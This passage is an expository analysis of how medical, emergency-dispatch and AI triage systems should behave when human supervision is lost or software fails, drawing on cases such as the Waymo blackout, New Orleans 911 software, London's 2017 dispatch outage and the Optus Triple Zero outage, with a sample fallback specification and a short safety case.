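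A hospital that looks only at ordinary days will not expect 500 requests in an hour. If patients' problems are unrelated, requests will exceed 125 in less than 1% of hours. They reach 500 only if something affects many patients at once. For example, the pressure in the oxygen pipes may drop, or the laboratory's computer may fail, so that every program lacks the same test result and requests instructions.

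The most efficient remedy is to answer the shared question once. If 400 of the 500 requests come from the laboratory failure and one decision covers all 400, staff have 100 left, which is a normal hour's work. Waymo does this when it marks a blacked-out region. But a wrong answer then affects every patient it covers, so a second person should check it, and staff should apply it to a few patients and watch them closely before applying it to the rest.

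### What a system can do while it waits

When nobody answers, designers have five main options. The table applies them to software that adjusts a ventilator, the machine that breathes for a patient who cannot.

| Option | What happens to the patient | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Breathing stops, with brain damage or death within minutes | When a delay does little harm, as with an acne prescription |
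| Hold the last safe setting | Breathing continues, but the setting may no longer suit the patient | For a limited time, if the patient is stable |
| Continue within limits approved in advance | The software can correct common problems, such as falling oxygen, up to a ceiling | When staff have tested both the problem and the correction |
| Pass to another human | A nurse at the bedside takes over | When that person is free and can work the controls |
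| Act freely | The software may change anything | Hard to justify, because nobody has tested everything it might do |

Stopping is the usual fail-safe design, but it works only if the system can stop in a harmless state. Engineers of self-driving cars call this state the minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for four years that its definition needs a minimum standard, because a car that stops in a lane of moving traffic has not reached a safe state. Stopping there may be fairly safe for the passenger, but not for a patient in an ambulance behind the car. Designers therefore have to consider everyone a stopped system affects.

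A ventilator cannot safely stop while a patient depends on it, so breath delivery has to be fail-operational. Adjustments to the settings don't have to be. For example, if the software that fine-tunes the oxygen fails, the machine can keep delivering breaths at a fixed setting. Designers should separate the two functions so that a fault or an unanswered question in the adjustment software cannot interrupt the breaths.

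It is safer to return to the last setting that a clinician approved, if the patient was stable on it, than to rely on the most recent setting. The software may have just lowered the oxygen because a sensor slipped off the patient's finger.

If the system passes the decision to another human, that person must not depend on the same staff or network as the first. San Francisco's dispatchers reached a hotline that the same surge had overwhelmed. A bedside nurse is independent in this way unless the failure that overwhelmed the supervisors has also set off alarms in several other rooms.

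### Limits approved in advance

Medicine already has devices and people that act within limits someone else has set. An automated external defibrillator never needs to contact a supervisor, because its designers and regulators decided beforehand which heart rhythms justify a shock. It relies on a clear signal, delivers only one treatment, and is used on people who will almost certainly die without help, a combination few triage decisions share.

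A safe fallback is harder to choose for an automated insulin pump, which treats a person with diabetes day and night. Every few minutes it reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the flow of insulin. Too much insulin can kill within hours, and too little for long enough can cause ketoacidosis, so the pump can't safely stop or keep adjusting the dose without sensor readings. If the sensor's signal disappears, some common pumps wait about 20 minutes and then return to a rate the patient and doctor have programmed. They do not keep the latest rate, which may have been high only because the patient had just eaten.

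*Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (FDA guidance, 2023) covers devices that measure a patient and adjust the treatment automatically. RegDesk, a consultancy, summarizes the guidance's definition of a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating. But a supervisor's failure to answer is not a fault in the device. The San Francisco cars were working when they stopped, so a specification also has to cover a working device whose supervisor is missing.

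Paramedics work under standing orders, which are written instructions from a doctor. The orders might allow them to give adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction without calling anyone, but require a call before a riskier treatment. Some services also list treatments that paramedics may give only if they have tried to reach a doctor and failed, and require a report afterwards. These lists give paramedics more authority when supervision fails, but only as much as a doctor chose in advance. Software could follow such orders too, but it would be less likely than a paramedic to notice that a patient who fits the written criteria obviously has a different condition.

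Space agencies have to plan for routine loss of supervision. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a reply can take almost 45 minutes, and the sun blocks most communication for about two weeks every couple of years. A doctor on Earth could advise on a rash or a broken wrist, but could not respond in time to help with a blocked airway. NASA, which calls its goal Earth-independent medical operations, has worked with Google on a prototype assistant that helps the crew member responsible for medical care diagnose and treat a patient. The software replaces the distant adviser, and a human who can see the patient still makes the decision. A hospital that loses contact with its remote specialists can use the same arrangement if it has trained someone on site.

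### Answering emergency calls in New Orleans

New Orleans lets software answer some 911 calls when no human can. According to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026), this became national news in 2026 after a newspaper ran a headline, which it later corrected, suggesting that AI would replace the city's call-takers. The 911 agency's director says the rule has applied for about two years, and Government Technology dates it to 2023.

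The software answers only if all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 meters of a crash already reported. These calls are a burden because each crash brings in 20 or more, according to Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. Tyler (2026), in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*, describes the steps. The software asks whether the call is about the accident at that location. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. After a "yes", the software says that the center knows about the accident, asks callers who were involved or have more information to stay on the line, and tells others they may hang up. The center records every call.

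If a woman's father collapses in their kitchen, 150 meters from a reported crash, while all operators are busy, the result depends on the first word she says.

| Her answer | What the software does | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| "No, my father has collapsed" | Returns her to the human queue | She loses a few seconds, or much more if she also loses her place in the queue |
| Silence, or an answer that makes no sense | Returns her to the human queue | The same |
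| "Yes" | Says that the center knows about the accident | She may hang up, believing that help is on its way to her father |

The third answer is plausible because her father has fallen, the software has asked about an "accident" and named a place near her home, and she is frightened. Tyler notes that speech recognition can struggle with accents, so the software may also mishear her. Asking about a "car crash" would be clearer than asking about an "accident". The message could end by telling callers to stay on the line if anyone else needs help.

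The rule also handles some other difficult callers well. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) quotes a commenter who wondered what would happen to a caller who has to be discreet and pretends to order a pizza. That caller has not said "yes", so the software returns the call to the human queue, where a person might still recognize the order as a call for help.

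The design is good because the software acts only after a specific answer, and anything unexpected goes to a human. It cannot cancel an ambulance or lower a call's priority, so the worst it can do is lead someone to hang up. The agency calls the tool a success. The center records these calls, so it could check how many people who hung up called again about something else. It should also set a time after which a crash no longer triggers the software, since a call from the same street two hours later is less likely to be about the crash.

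### Whether losing supervision may ever give a system more authority

The New Orleans software has no authority on an ordinary call. It gains some only when humans are busy, and many people who write about the control of AI would object to that in principle.

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose letting AI decide alone on low-risk matters such as data entry, but restricting it to supporting a human decision where the risk is high. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) want every diagnostic system to have an override that lets a patient or clinician have a human review its output before anyone acts on it. They consider this non-negotiable however accurate the system is, but they present their principles as hypotheses to test rather than findings.

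A strict rule makes practical sense. If software gains powers when its connection fails, anyone who cuts the connection can give it those powers. A hospital that employs too few supervisors would also end up with more and more unsupervised decisions, without anyone having decided that it should. And supervision is most likely to fail during a disaster, when the cases are also least like those in the software's tests.

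The opposing argument is that people also die when the system does nothing and no clinician can be reached. Brown and Yamoah's own examples include software in Tanzania that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Radiologists are scarce there, and the software can work without the internet or a trained reader on site. In an early evaluation, it gave a random patient with tuberculosis a higher score than a random person without the disease 84 percent of the time. It will miss some cases, and those patients may go untreated and infect others. But if a clinic has no one to read the X-rays, switching the software off could leave more cases undetected.

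A human override may also offer less protection than it seems to. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) argues that developers use the phrase "human in the loop" to make systems sound safe without showing that the human has any effect. It cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone. The paper calls for evidence that the person can intervene and that the intervention helps, but it does not conclude that machines should act unsupervised. By that standard, Waymo's confirmation requests provided real oversight at 3 p.m. but hardly any by 6 p.m.

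The two sides disagree less about tuberculosis than they seem to. The software can refer a patient for a sputum test today, and a radiologist elsewhere can review the X-ray next week. A system can act immediately and still be open to override, as long as someone can correct the action later.

They do disagree about decisions that must be made within minutes and can't be undone. For those decisions, the answer depends on whether approval in advance counts as supervision. A doctor who writes a standing order has thought about the situation but has not seen the particular patient. A strict rule that software may never do more when unsupervised than when supervised would forbid a digital version of the orders paramedics follow when they lose contact, even if that version saved lives.

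A more defensible rule is that lost contact may activate only powers that clinicians have tested and approved for that situation. Someone could still cut the connection to activate those powers, so the hospital should approve only powers whose misuse it could tolerate on any day, and investigate every loss of contact. Staff shortages need a separate limit, such as a maximum number of unsupervised hours per month, after which the hospital must add supervisors or reduce its use of the software.

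### Comparing the harm of an error with the harm of waiting

For a particular decision, the hospital can compare the two dangers directly. Suppose that a patient's risk of death rises by *h* percentage points for every minute without treatment, and that a human can respond in *t* minutes. Waiting then costs *h* × *t* points. If the software acts at once, it is wrong with probability *e*. A wrong action adds *H* points of risk, and the original problem still goes untreated until the human arrives. The expected harm from acting is therefore *e* × (*H* + *h* × *t*). Acting is better when this is smaller than *h* × *t*, which means when

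*e* < (*h* × *t*) / (*H* + *h* × *t*)

The next table uses invented figures, with *h* at 1 point per minute and *H* at 20 points.

| Time until a human can respond | Harm from waiting | Software should act if its error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 point | 5% |
| 5 minutes | 5 points | 20% |
| 20 minutes | 20 points | 50% |
| 60 minutes | 60 points | 75% |

If the software is wrong in 4 percent of ordinary cases, it should act even when a human is only a minute away. If its error rate rises to 30 percent in a crisis, it should act only if the wait is longer than about 8.6 minutes. A crisis can both lengthen the wait and raise the error rate, and nobody can tell from the principle alone which change matters more.

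The hospital can measure the wait fairly easily from the length of its queue. It cannot measure the error rate at the time, because nobody is free to look for errors. Error rates from ordinary days may be far too low. The hospital can test the software on cases like those it expects in a disaster, but it will have few of them. If the software makes no mistake in 30 independent cases, its true error rate could still be about 10 percent, by the rule for perfect results given earlier. With *e* at 10 percent, the software should act only if the wait is longer than about 2.2 minutes. Both figures assume that the test cases resemble the real disaster.

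The hospital has more control over *H*, the harm that a wrong action can do. If the software may change the treatment only in small steps that staff can reverse, a wrong action might add 4 points of risk instead of 20. With a 30 percent error rate, acting would be better after 1.7 minutes instead of 8.6. Such limits therefore make the decision depend less on the error rate, which the hospital knows least about. But a small correction may be too weak to help a patient who needs a large one.

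The formula leaves out mistakes by the human who eventually responds. Counting them would make it right for the system to act a little more often. The formula also leaves out other patients, such as a second caller who needs the same ambulance. The harm from each minute of delay is also rarely constant. A blocked airway becomes fatal within minutes, while a slow infection may allow an hour before delay matters much, so the hospital should make the comparison separately for each kind of emergency.

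Making a system less cautious to avoid a queue also carries risks. After the blackout, Waymo changed its software so that cars would cross dark intersections more decisively. That was a reasonable response to the backlog, but cars can go ahead when they should have stopped. In May 2026, the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some had driven into flooded roads in Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times.

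### A specification for lost supervision

The following example is for software that adjusts a ventilator's oxygen while clinicians supervise from another room. The numbers are placeholders, and the hospital's clinicians would have to choose and test their own.

1. **Detecting the loss.** The software sends a test signal every 10 seconds and treats three missed replies as a lost connection. It also measures how long its oldest request has waited, and treats two minutes without an answer from a person as lost supervision even if the connection works. Waymo's median one-way delay to its American assistants is about 150 milliseconds, but that figure says nothing about how long a car waits for an assistant to become free. The hospital should write its thresholds down and justify them. Companies that run self-driving cars appear to set their own limits for unsafe network delays, according to Axios'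 *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

2. **Warning people early.** If requests from all patients together reach twice their usual number within 10 minutes, the software alerts the person in charge, who can call in more staff or answer a shared question once. In San Francisco, nearly an hour passed between the sharp rise in requests and the suspension of service. When supervision is lost, an alarm also sounds at the bedside, where someone may be able to help.

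3. **What the software may do.** If the patient's blood oxygen falls below a set level and two sensors agree, the software may raise the oxygen in steps of 10 percentage points, up to a ceiling of 80 percent. It may lower it again, but not below the last setting that a clinician approved. If the sensors disagree, it returns to that approved setting. It may not change the pressure or the rate of breathing, and it may not silence an alarm. Clinicians can exclude a patient for whom these limits would be dangerous.

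4. **For how long.** The permission lasts 30 minutes. The software cannot renew it, but a nurse who has examined the patient can. When the permission expires, the ventilator keeps breathing for the patient at the current setting and the alarm becomes more urgent. A time limit that switched off the treatment would bring back the danger that the limits were meant to avoid. A long period at high oxygen can injure the lungs, so the current setting is only a way to gain time.

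5. **What it records.** The ventilator stores the time at which supervision ended and returned, all sensor readings, every change, every unanswered request and the software version. It keeps this record in its own memory so that a network failure cannot erase it. Afterwards, clinicians review every case in which the software acted and a sample of those in which it did nothing. This gives the hospital its first real estimate of the error rate in a crisis, which it can use to tighten or widen the limits.

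6. **How humans take back control.** A restored connection does not end the emergency mode by itself, because the supervisors may still have hundreds of requests waiting. The software merges repeated requests from the same patient, removes those that no longer apply and puts the least stable patients first. For each patient, a clinician sees the approved setting, the current one and every change in between, and then confirms that they are taking over. Until they do, the software continues within its limits, so that there is never a moment when each side assumes the other is in control. A switch at the bedside overrides the software at any time and works without a network. California's rules likewise require companies to give first responders access to a manual override, and in December 2025 first responders had to move at least two of Waymo's cars by hand.

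## Preparing for outages and overload

During the San Francisco blackout, the cars kept working but their supervisors fell behind. Software can also stop working and leave staff to carry on without it. Most control rooms and hospitals still fall back on paper, and how well that protects patients depends largely on how soon someone notices the failure and how many cases an hour staff can then handle.

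### London, New Year's Day 2017

London's ambulance control rooms usually take 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 a.m., but on New Year's Day they take more than 2,500. At 12:30 a.m. on January 1, 2017, their dispatch software became too slow to use. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) traces the failure to an upgrade 18 months earlier, after which a database feature called the Recycle Bin no longer emptied properly. Under that night's heavy use, the process that managed the Recycle Bin used all the computing resources. An independent review found that the service had not regularly tested and maintained the software.

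A neglected fault like this can stay hidden for months and then stop the system on its busiest night, when there is no spare capacity. Planners should therefore consider that a surge in calls may make an outage more likely.

Staff switched to paper forms and a card index that followed the same triage system as the software. They had trained for this regularly, but paper is much slower, and they could not keep up. They concentrated on finding the sickest patients and sent some low-risk callers to the health service's non-emergency line. Neighboring ambulance services had agreed to help in such a case, but they were busy with their own New Year's calls and could do little. The London service then had calls redirected to other emergency services, which answered 494 of them.

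The software was running again within 90 minutes, but staff still had to enter the paper records while new calls arrived, and it took another four hours to return to normal. The paper operation lasted about six hours in all.

One patient who died that night may have waited longer because of the outage and the number of calls. The call-taker had given the call the second-highest priority and stayed on the line because no ambulance could go straight away. When the patient's condition suddenly worsened, the call-taker raised the priority. An ambulance arrived in 12 minutes, but the patient had died. The report left it to the coroner to decide whether the delay had affected the outcome, and found no other significant harm.

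On April 26, 2017, the service switched to paper so that engineers could repair the software. It chose the night hours, when few people call. The repair failed, and staff stayed on paper until 1:30 p.m. the next day, with no measurable delays and no diverted calls.

This was a harder test than a quiet night alone. London receives about 5,000 calls on an ordinary day, which works out to about 240 an hour outside the night hours. Staff using paper handled roughly that rate on a spring morning, when they knew about the switch in advance. A successful drill shows only that the fallback works at that day's load, and on New Year's Day more than 400 calls an hour came in. The paper system's limit probably lay between these two rates, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone had measured it.

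### Fourteen hours without emergency calls in Australia

London's staff knew at once that their software had failed. By contrast, when the Australian phone company Optus blocked hundreds of calls to Triple Zero, the national emergency number, for almost 14 hours on September 18, 2025, it was unaware of the problem for most of that time.

Kerry Schott led an independent review for Optus, and TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, republished a detailed account of it. Optus and its contractor Nokia were upgrading a firewall in South Australia. Earlier upgrades of this type had left the equipment connected, but this time an engineer decided to isolate it "to err on the side of caution". Isolating it required rerouting traffic first, and the instructions Nokia used left out this step.

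When Nokia locked the gateway shortly after midnight, ordinary calls soon went through by other routes, but most emergency calls failed. A phone has to register afresh for each emergency call, and many phones failed to connect to another gateway or another company's network. Of 605 emergency calls, 84 got through by another route within Optus, 66 got through on a competitor's network, and 455 failed.

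An earlier safety measure probably made this worse. Optus had cut the time a phone keeps trying to connect from 600 seconds to 10, so that a certain Google phone could retry sooner after a failed call. During the outage, the shorter limit seems to have made phones less likely to reach another network. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that many calls that got through took 40 to 60 seconds to connect, and that Schott doubted people in an emergency would wait that long while hearing only silence.

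Optus and Nokia missed several chances to notice the failure:

- An alert went off within minutes, and Nokia put it down to the planned work. After a second alert half an hour later, Optus asked whether the upgrade was the cause, but nobody investigated.
- Checks after the work showed that more calls were failing, and nobody noticed.
- Five customers told Optus that they could not reach Triple Zero, the first at 10:13 a.m. Operators followed a script about immediate danger and passed none of these reports on.

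Optus made test calls only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m. Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20 p.m., and emergency calls worked again within minutes.

Optus's chief executive first said that the company's measurements had looked normal and that it did not specifically monitor emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. The Schott review found that Optus did monitor them, but only as a national total. Telstra, which answers all Triple Zero calls, did not notice the loss either. It told a parliamentary inquiry that the loss was within the normal daily variation, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. Telstra answers about 32,000 calls a day, or nearly 19,000 in 14 hours, so the 455 missing calls were only about 2.4 percent of the total. The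 share was much larger in the affected regions, but nobody was monitoring it there.

Early reports linked the outage to four deaths. Optus later said that police had connected only two of them to the failed calls, and Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) still gave that number in July 2026. That month the communications regulator sued Optus in the Federal Court, alleging 1,005 breaches, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000 (ACMA, 2026). The alleged breaches outnumber the callers because they cover two separate duties, to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls there. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

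The review attributed the outage to at least ten mistakes and a lack of care. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, a blog post, objects that the engineer who did the upgrade followed the chosen procedure exactly, after three colleagues had approved it. Its question is why the wrong procedure looked right to all of them. Answering that would help prevent the next such mistake, but some mistakes will always get through. A single test call from South Australia after the gateway was locked would probably have exposed this mistake before most of the 455 callers needed help.

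Optus has since expanded its automated test calls and created a team to monitor emergency calls constantly (The Nightly's *Singtel flags Optus minority stake sale as telco faces pressure*). In September 2026 another fault blocked 46 emergency calls (Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026)) and lasted 76 minutes (The Straits Times' *Australia vows to bolster resilience of telco networks after Optus outage*). Better monitoring may explain why this outage was shorter, but the fault also disrupted ordinary calls, which makes a failure much easier to notice.

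### What hospital outages do to patients

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Technicians had to repair each one by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34 percent. The researchers found them through internet scans of hospital systems that they were already running to detect cyberattacks. Of the 1,098 affected services they examined, 239 had a direct role in patient care, such as viewing scans or monitoring a fetus during labor. In the larger of their two sets of measurements, 58 percent of disruptions ended within six hours, but 8 percent lasted more than two days.

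The study covered only hospitals that use Epic's record software. It measured whether systems responded over the internet and did not measure harm to patients. It may have counted some systems as down that still worked inside the hospital, and it may have missed failures in systems that cannot be reached from outside.

The best evidence on harm comes from attacks using ransomware, malicious software that locks an organization's computers until it pays. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) uses billing records from Medicare, the American insurance program mainly for older people. The working paper of the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers compared attacked hospitals, before and during the attack, with others in the same state. They left out the closest hospitals because those take in diverted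 patients.

Hospitals hit by ransomware treated 17 to 24 percent fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already admitted when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38 percent. For example, if 3 in 100 of these patients would normally have died, the increase would bring that to about 4 in 100. This group is the most informative because the attack could not have influenced who was admitted.

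*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the study's estimate as 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years. Its review of 59 studies also describes how patients are harmed. Urgent blood results arrive late, laboratories mix up names on samples, and intensive-care staff have to calculate doses that a computer normally works out. Staff who miss an allergy on admission are unlikely to discover it later on the ward. The review also includes 184 Reddit posts, some of which describe deaths. Most of the posts can't be verified, but they suggest failures that a hospital could include in its drills, such as electronic doors that stayed locked during an emergency.

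The evidence on neighboring hospitals conflicts. McGlave and colleagues found that these hospitals absorbed most of the displaced patients with no increase in deaths. But Straw and colleagues cite a study by Pham and others in which the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40 to 4.5 percent at hospitals near an attacked one. Pham's study followed one attack, and few people in one area have a cardiac arrest within a few weeks, so chance may explain part of the fall. Both findings could also be correct, because an average over all patients can hide severe harm to the few who need treatment within minutes.

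The same problem arises with national figures. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware hit the English health service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found no significant change in total activity across the country, although infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day.

The 34 to 38 percent figure reflects the harm from general computer failure. It is not an estimate for AI, because losing only an AI triage tool would presumably do less harm than losing records, laboratory and telephones together. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals work without their normal systems for more than 24 days on average after a successful attack, so a fallback plan that relies on everyone working double shifts will not last long enough.

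### Depending on an AI provider

Many hospitals that use a large AI model rent it from a company that runs it on the company's own computers. These hospitals can lose the tool, or control of it, in three additional ways that they cannot fix themselves.

Several hospitals may depend on the same provider. Suppose two neighboring hospitals plan to take each other's patients during an outage, and each one's triage tool is down 1 percent of the time (an invented figure). If the failures are unrelated, both tools are down together 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If both tools run on the same model from the same provider, they always fail together, for about 88 hours a year. Products with different names may still share a model or a data center, so a hospital has to ask its supplier and its neighbors what their tools run on.

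The provider may also change the model without telling anyone. The faulty CrowdStrike update was obvious because it crashed computers, but a model that has become slightly more likely to let patients wait still answers promptly and fluently, so the failure would be as hard to notice as the one at Optus. Weilnhammer and colleagues' psychiatric test showed that this can happen even when a new version is more accurate overall.

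To detect such a change, a hospital can run the same 200 written cases every night and count how many answers differ from the original ones. Even if the model hasn't changed, about 12 of the 200 will differ at the rate Xiao and colleagues measured for ChatGPT-5.5. Fifteen differences would therefore be weak evidence of a change, but 30 would be very unlikely to occur by chance, and the hospital should then stop relying on the tool until someone has reviewed the changed answers. It should also act on a smaller number if most of the changes are toward less urgent care.

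Finally, a government order can make a model unavailable overnight. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A triage tool that ran on one of them would have been without its model for 19 days, even if the hospital and the provider had done everything right.

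A contract can require notice before updates and keep an old version available for some months, but it cannot bind a government. A second model from another company protects against withdrawal only if the hospital has tested that model on its own cases, because models differ in how readily they send patients to emergency care. Without testing, the backup may fail as London's untested standby server did in 1992. A model that runs on the hospital's own computers avoids the risk of withdrawal, but it needs staff to maintain it and fails when the local network does. Whichever backup it chooses, the hospital also needs a way to work without AI.

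### Deciding what must keep working

Preparation starts with a list of what patients must still receive during an outage and how soon. The London reviews recommended that the ambulance service agree on and publish such levels. For an emergency department, the list might begin like this, with numbers that its clinicians would have to replace:

| Task | Minimum during an outage | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
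| Recognizing patients who need treatment at once | A nurse sees every new arrival | 5 minutes |
| Checking for allergies | Staff ask before giving any drug and write down the answer | None |
| Urgent blood results | The laboratory phones the ward | 1 hour |
| Drafting notes and bills | May stop | 3 days |

Suppliers usually promise that a system will be available for a certain percentage of the time. Between December 2013 and November 2016, London's dispatch software had ten unplanned outages totaling about 33 hours, so it was available almost 99.9 percent of the time. Eight of these outages caused no significant concern. The 2017 failure lasted no longer than several of the earlier ones, but it came on the worst night of the year for an outage. A contract should therefore set a separate limit on downtime during the busiest hours.

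The list should also name the person who may order the switch to the fallback and the conditions for ordering it. London's software slowed down before it became unusable, so a suitable trigger might be a screen that takes more than ten seconds to respond. Instructions have to be short. One of Optus's crisis manuals was more than 40 pages long, and Schott said that nobody reads that much in a crisis. London's control rooms use laminated cards that show which fields on the paper form staff must fill in.

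### Noticing the failure independently

A system's status display may show no fault even when callers hear only silence. The most direct check is to send a test case along the same path as a real one, such as a test call to the emergency number for a phone network, or an invented patient with an obvious emergency for a triage tool. The triage check should follow the case through to the nurse's screen, and the case should be labelled as a test so that nobody goes looking for the patient.

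Suppose a phone in each region makes a test call every ten minutes during an outage like the one at Optus, in which three quarters of emergency calls failed. The chance that three test calls in a row get through is 0.25³, or about 1.6 percent, so the company would almost certainly know within half an hour. This assumes the results are independent, but a phone with strong reception from a competitor might connect every time, so testers should use several models in different places.

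Test calls also take up call-takers' time, and Australian rules require phone companies to limit calls that are not genuine. The company therefore has to arrange test calls with the emergency service, ideally so that they get an automatic reply. If a test call fails, someone should immediately try again from a second phone before anyone declares an outage.

Reports from real callers are another independent way to detect an outage. Someone who says that the emergency number does not work should reach a technician within minutes, even if they are no longer in danger. During planned work, staff should assume that the work caused any alarm and reverse the change first, if that is safe. At Optus, Nokia also assumed that the work had caused the alert, but ignored the alert for that reason.

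### Measuring the fallback in cases per hour

Each stage's hourly capacity is the number of staff times 60, divided by the minutes each case takes. The fallback can go no faster than its slowest stage. The next table uses invented figures for a control room working on paper and assumes, for simplicity, that every call goes through all three stages.

| Stage | Staff | Minutes per case | Cases per hour |
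|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the call | 40 | 8 | 300 |
| Sorting and carrying forms | 4 | 1 | 240 |
| Choosing and sending an ambulance | 24 | 5 | 288 |

This room can handle 240 cases an hour. Ten more call-takers would not raise that limit, because forms would pile up waiting for the four people who carry them. Two more people to carry forms would raise it to 288. At London's New Year's rate of about 420 calls an hour, the room would still fall behind by 132 cases every hour, not counting repeat calls from people asking where the ambulance was. Long waits would begin somewhat below the limit, as in the supervisors' queue.

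Managers have to decide beforehand how to handle calls beyond their service's capacity. They can call in staff, send low-risk callers elsewhere or ask other services for help. Other services may be able to take on only part of the work. Other agencies answered and triaged 494 calls for London, but London still had to send the ambulances. Helpers should also be far enough away that they are unlikely to be overloaded at the same time, and should use a different software provider.

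A hospital can make the same calculation for a triage tool. If 30 patients an hour arrive at the peak and a nurse needs six minutes to assess each patient without it, three nurses would be busy every minute, so the hospital needs at least four. The six-minute figure should come from a recent measurement, because nurses who have relied on the tool for years may have become slower or less accurate without it.

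### Drills at peak load

NHS England's review recommended that the London service deliberately switch off its software while preparing for events such as New Year's Eve and the Notting Hill Carnival. The service also planned to run a paper exercise with every shift that year. A drill with only the best team would reveal little about the others. Ambulance crews need practice too, because a control room working on paper depends on what they report.

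Holding the first full drill at the real peak would endanger patients. A center can start by replaying last year's busiest hours in a training room, with actors as callers, and increasing the call rate until the queue no longer shrinks. This measures capacity safely, but it leaves out the radios, the crews and most of the stress. Live drills can follow on busier and busier shifts, with extra clinicians on duty and the software ready to take over. The center should decide in advance when to stop a live drill, for example if any caller waits longer than 15 seconds.

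Staff usually start a planned drill with empty forms and a clear desk, but a real outage leaves them with half-finished calls on frozen screens and ambulances whose destinations they can no longer see. Some training-room drills should therefore start without warning. Others should test whether staff could work manually for weeks, with enough forms, enough rest and a way to hand over cases between shifts.

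During each drill, someone should record the cases handled per hour at each stage, along with missing entries and wrong urgency levels. In London's planned exercise of February 2017, managers checked the forms as staff filled them in, to correct mistakes on the spot.

### Putting the paper records back

Emergency services need a separate plan for returning to normal after an outage. In London, returning to normal took more than twice as long as repairing the software. At 420 calls an hour, about 630 calls would have come in during the 90 minutes the computers were down. If ten people each take three minutes per record, they need just over three hours to enter 630 records, and they cannot answer calls during that time.

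Before anyone enters a record, technicians should check that the software is stable and its data complete. Some staff should then enter new cases directly into the software while others enter the old ones. Those entering old cases should begin with patients who are still waiting and with information that could prevent harm, such as allergies and drugs already given. Closed cases can wait until the next day.

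Every paper form needs a unique number from the start. London's staff added computer numbers to calls afterwards, which could link a call to the wrong incident. The reviews recommended writing the form's own number in the call log and on the crew's patient record, so that staff could match all three later. Earlier London outages also left "ghost calls" in the system. A second person should therefore compare the list of open cases with the paper forms to make sure no ambulance goes out twice and no patient drops off the list.

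AI tools need particular care after an outage because they calculate from whatever the record contains. If staff have been recording on paper for six hours, a sepsis alarm may have no new measurements and keep using the last normal ones. If staff then enter all the paper readings with the current time, the software may treat a slow decline as a sudden collapse. Staff should enter the time they took each reading, and the screen should show "not assessed" for each patient until the record is complete.

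## Judging whether the system may go live and stay in use

Someone has to decide whether the results of tests, hazard lists and drills together justify using the system on patients. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision in writing. It contains a claim about what is safe enough, evidence such as test results and drill records, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. A test report alone lacks this argument, so it doesn't explain why results from last year's calls should hold for next winter's callers.

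### A short safety case for ranking ambulance calls

Suppose that an ambulance service wants software to rank waiting patients, so that the next free ambulance goes to the sickest. All the details and figures in this example are invented. The service makes this claim:

> The county's control room may use version 3.2 of the software, at up to 60 calls an hour, to rank waiting patients for a dispatcher to confirm. Patients will be at least as safe as with the present method.

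The claim does not cover other counties, busier hours, later versions of the software or unsupervised use. It compares the software with the current method of ranking patients because no method is perfect.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The service knows which mistakes would be dangerous | A hazard analysis by dispatchers, call-takers and crews |
| The software rarely ranks an emergency too low | It did so for 3 of 600 recorded emergencies, and the present method for 9 |
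| Dispatchers catch most of the remaining mistakes | In simulated shifts, they corrected 27 of 45 planted mistakes |
| The control room can work without the software | A paper drill at 45 calls an hour |
| The evidence stays valid | The seller must announce updates, and the service repeats the tests before installing one |

A reviewer should assume that the claim is false and look for the reason. The reviewer could start with the 600 emergencies. If 40 of the callers spoke through an interpreter and two of the three misses were among them, the software missed 5 percent of that group. With so few calls, the true miss rate could be from about 1 to 17 percent. The service could exclude these callers from the claim and have dispatchers rank their calls by hand until it has more recordings.

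The evidence should cover the final order of patients, not only the order the software proposes. The seller might multiply the software's miss rate of 0.5 percent by the 40 percent of planted mistakes that dispatchers fail to catch, and conclude that only 0.2 percent of emergencies end up ranked too low. This calculation assumes that dispatchers notice the software's own mistakes as easily as planted ones. It also leaves out any correct rankings that dispatchers may change for the worse.

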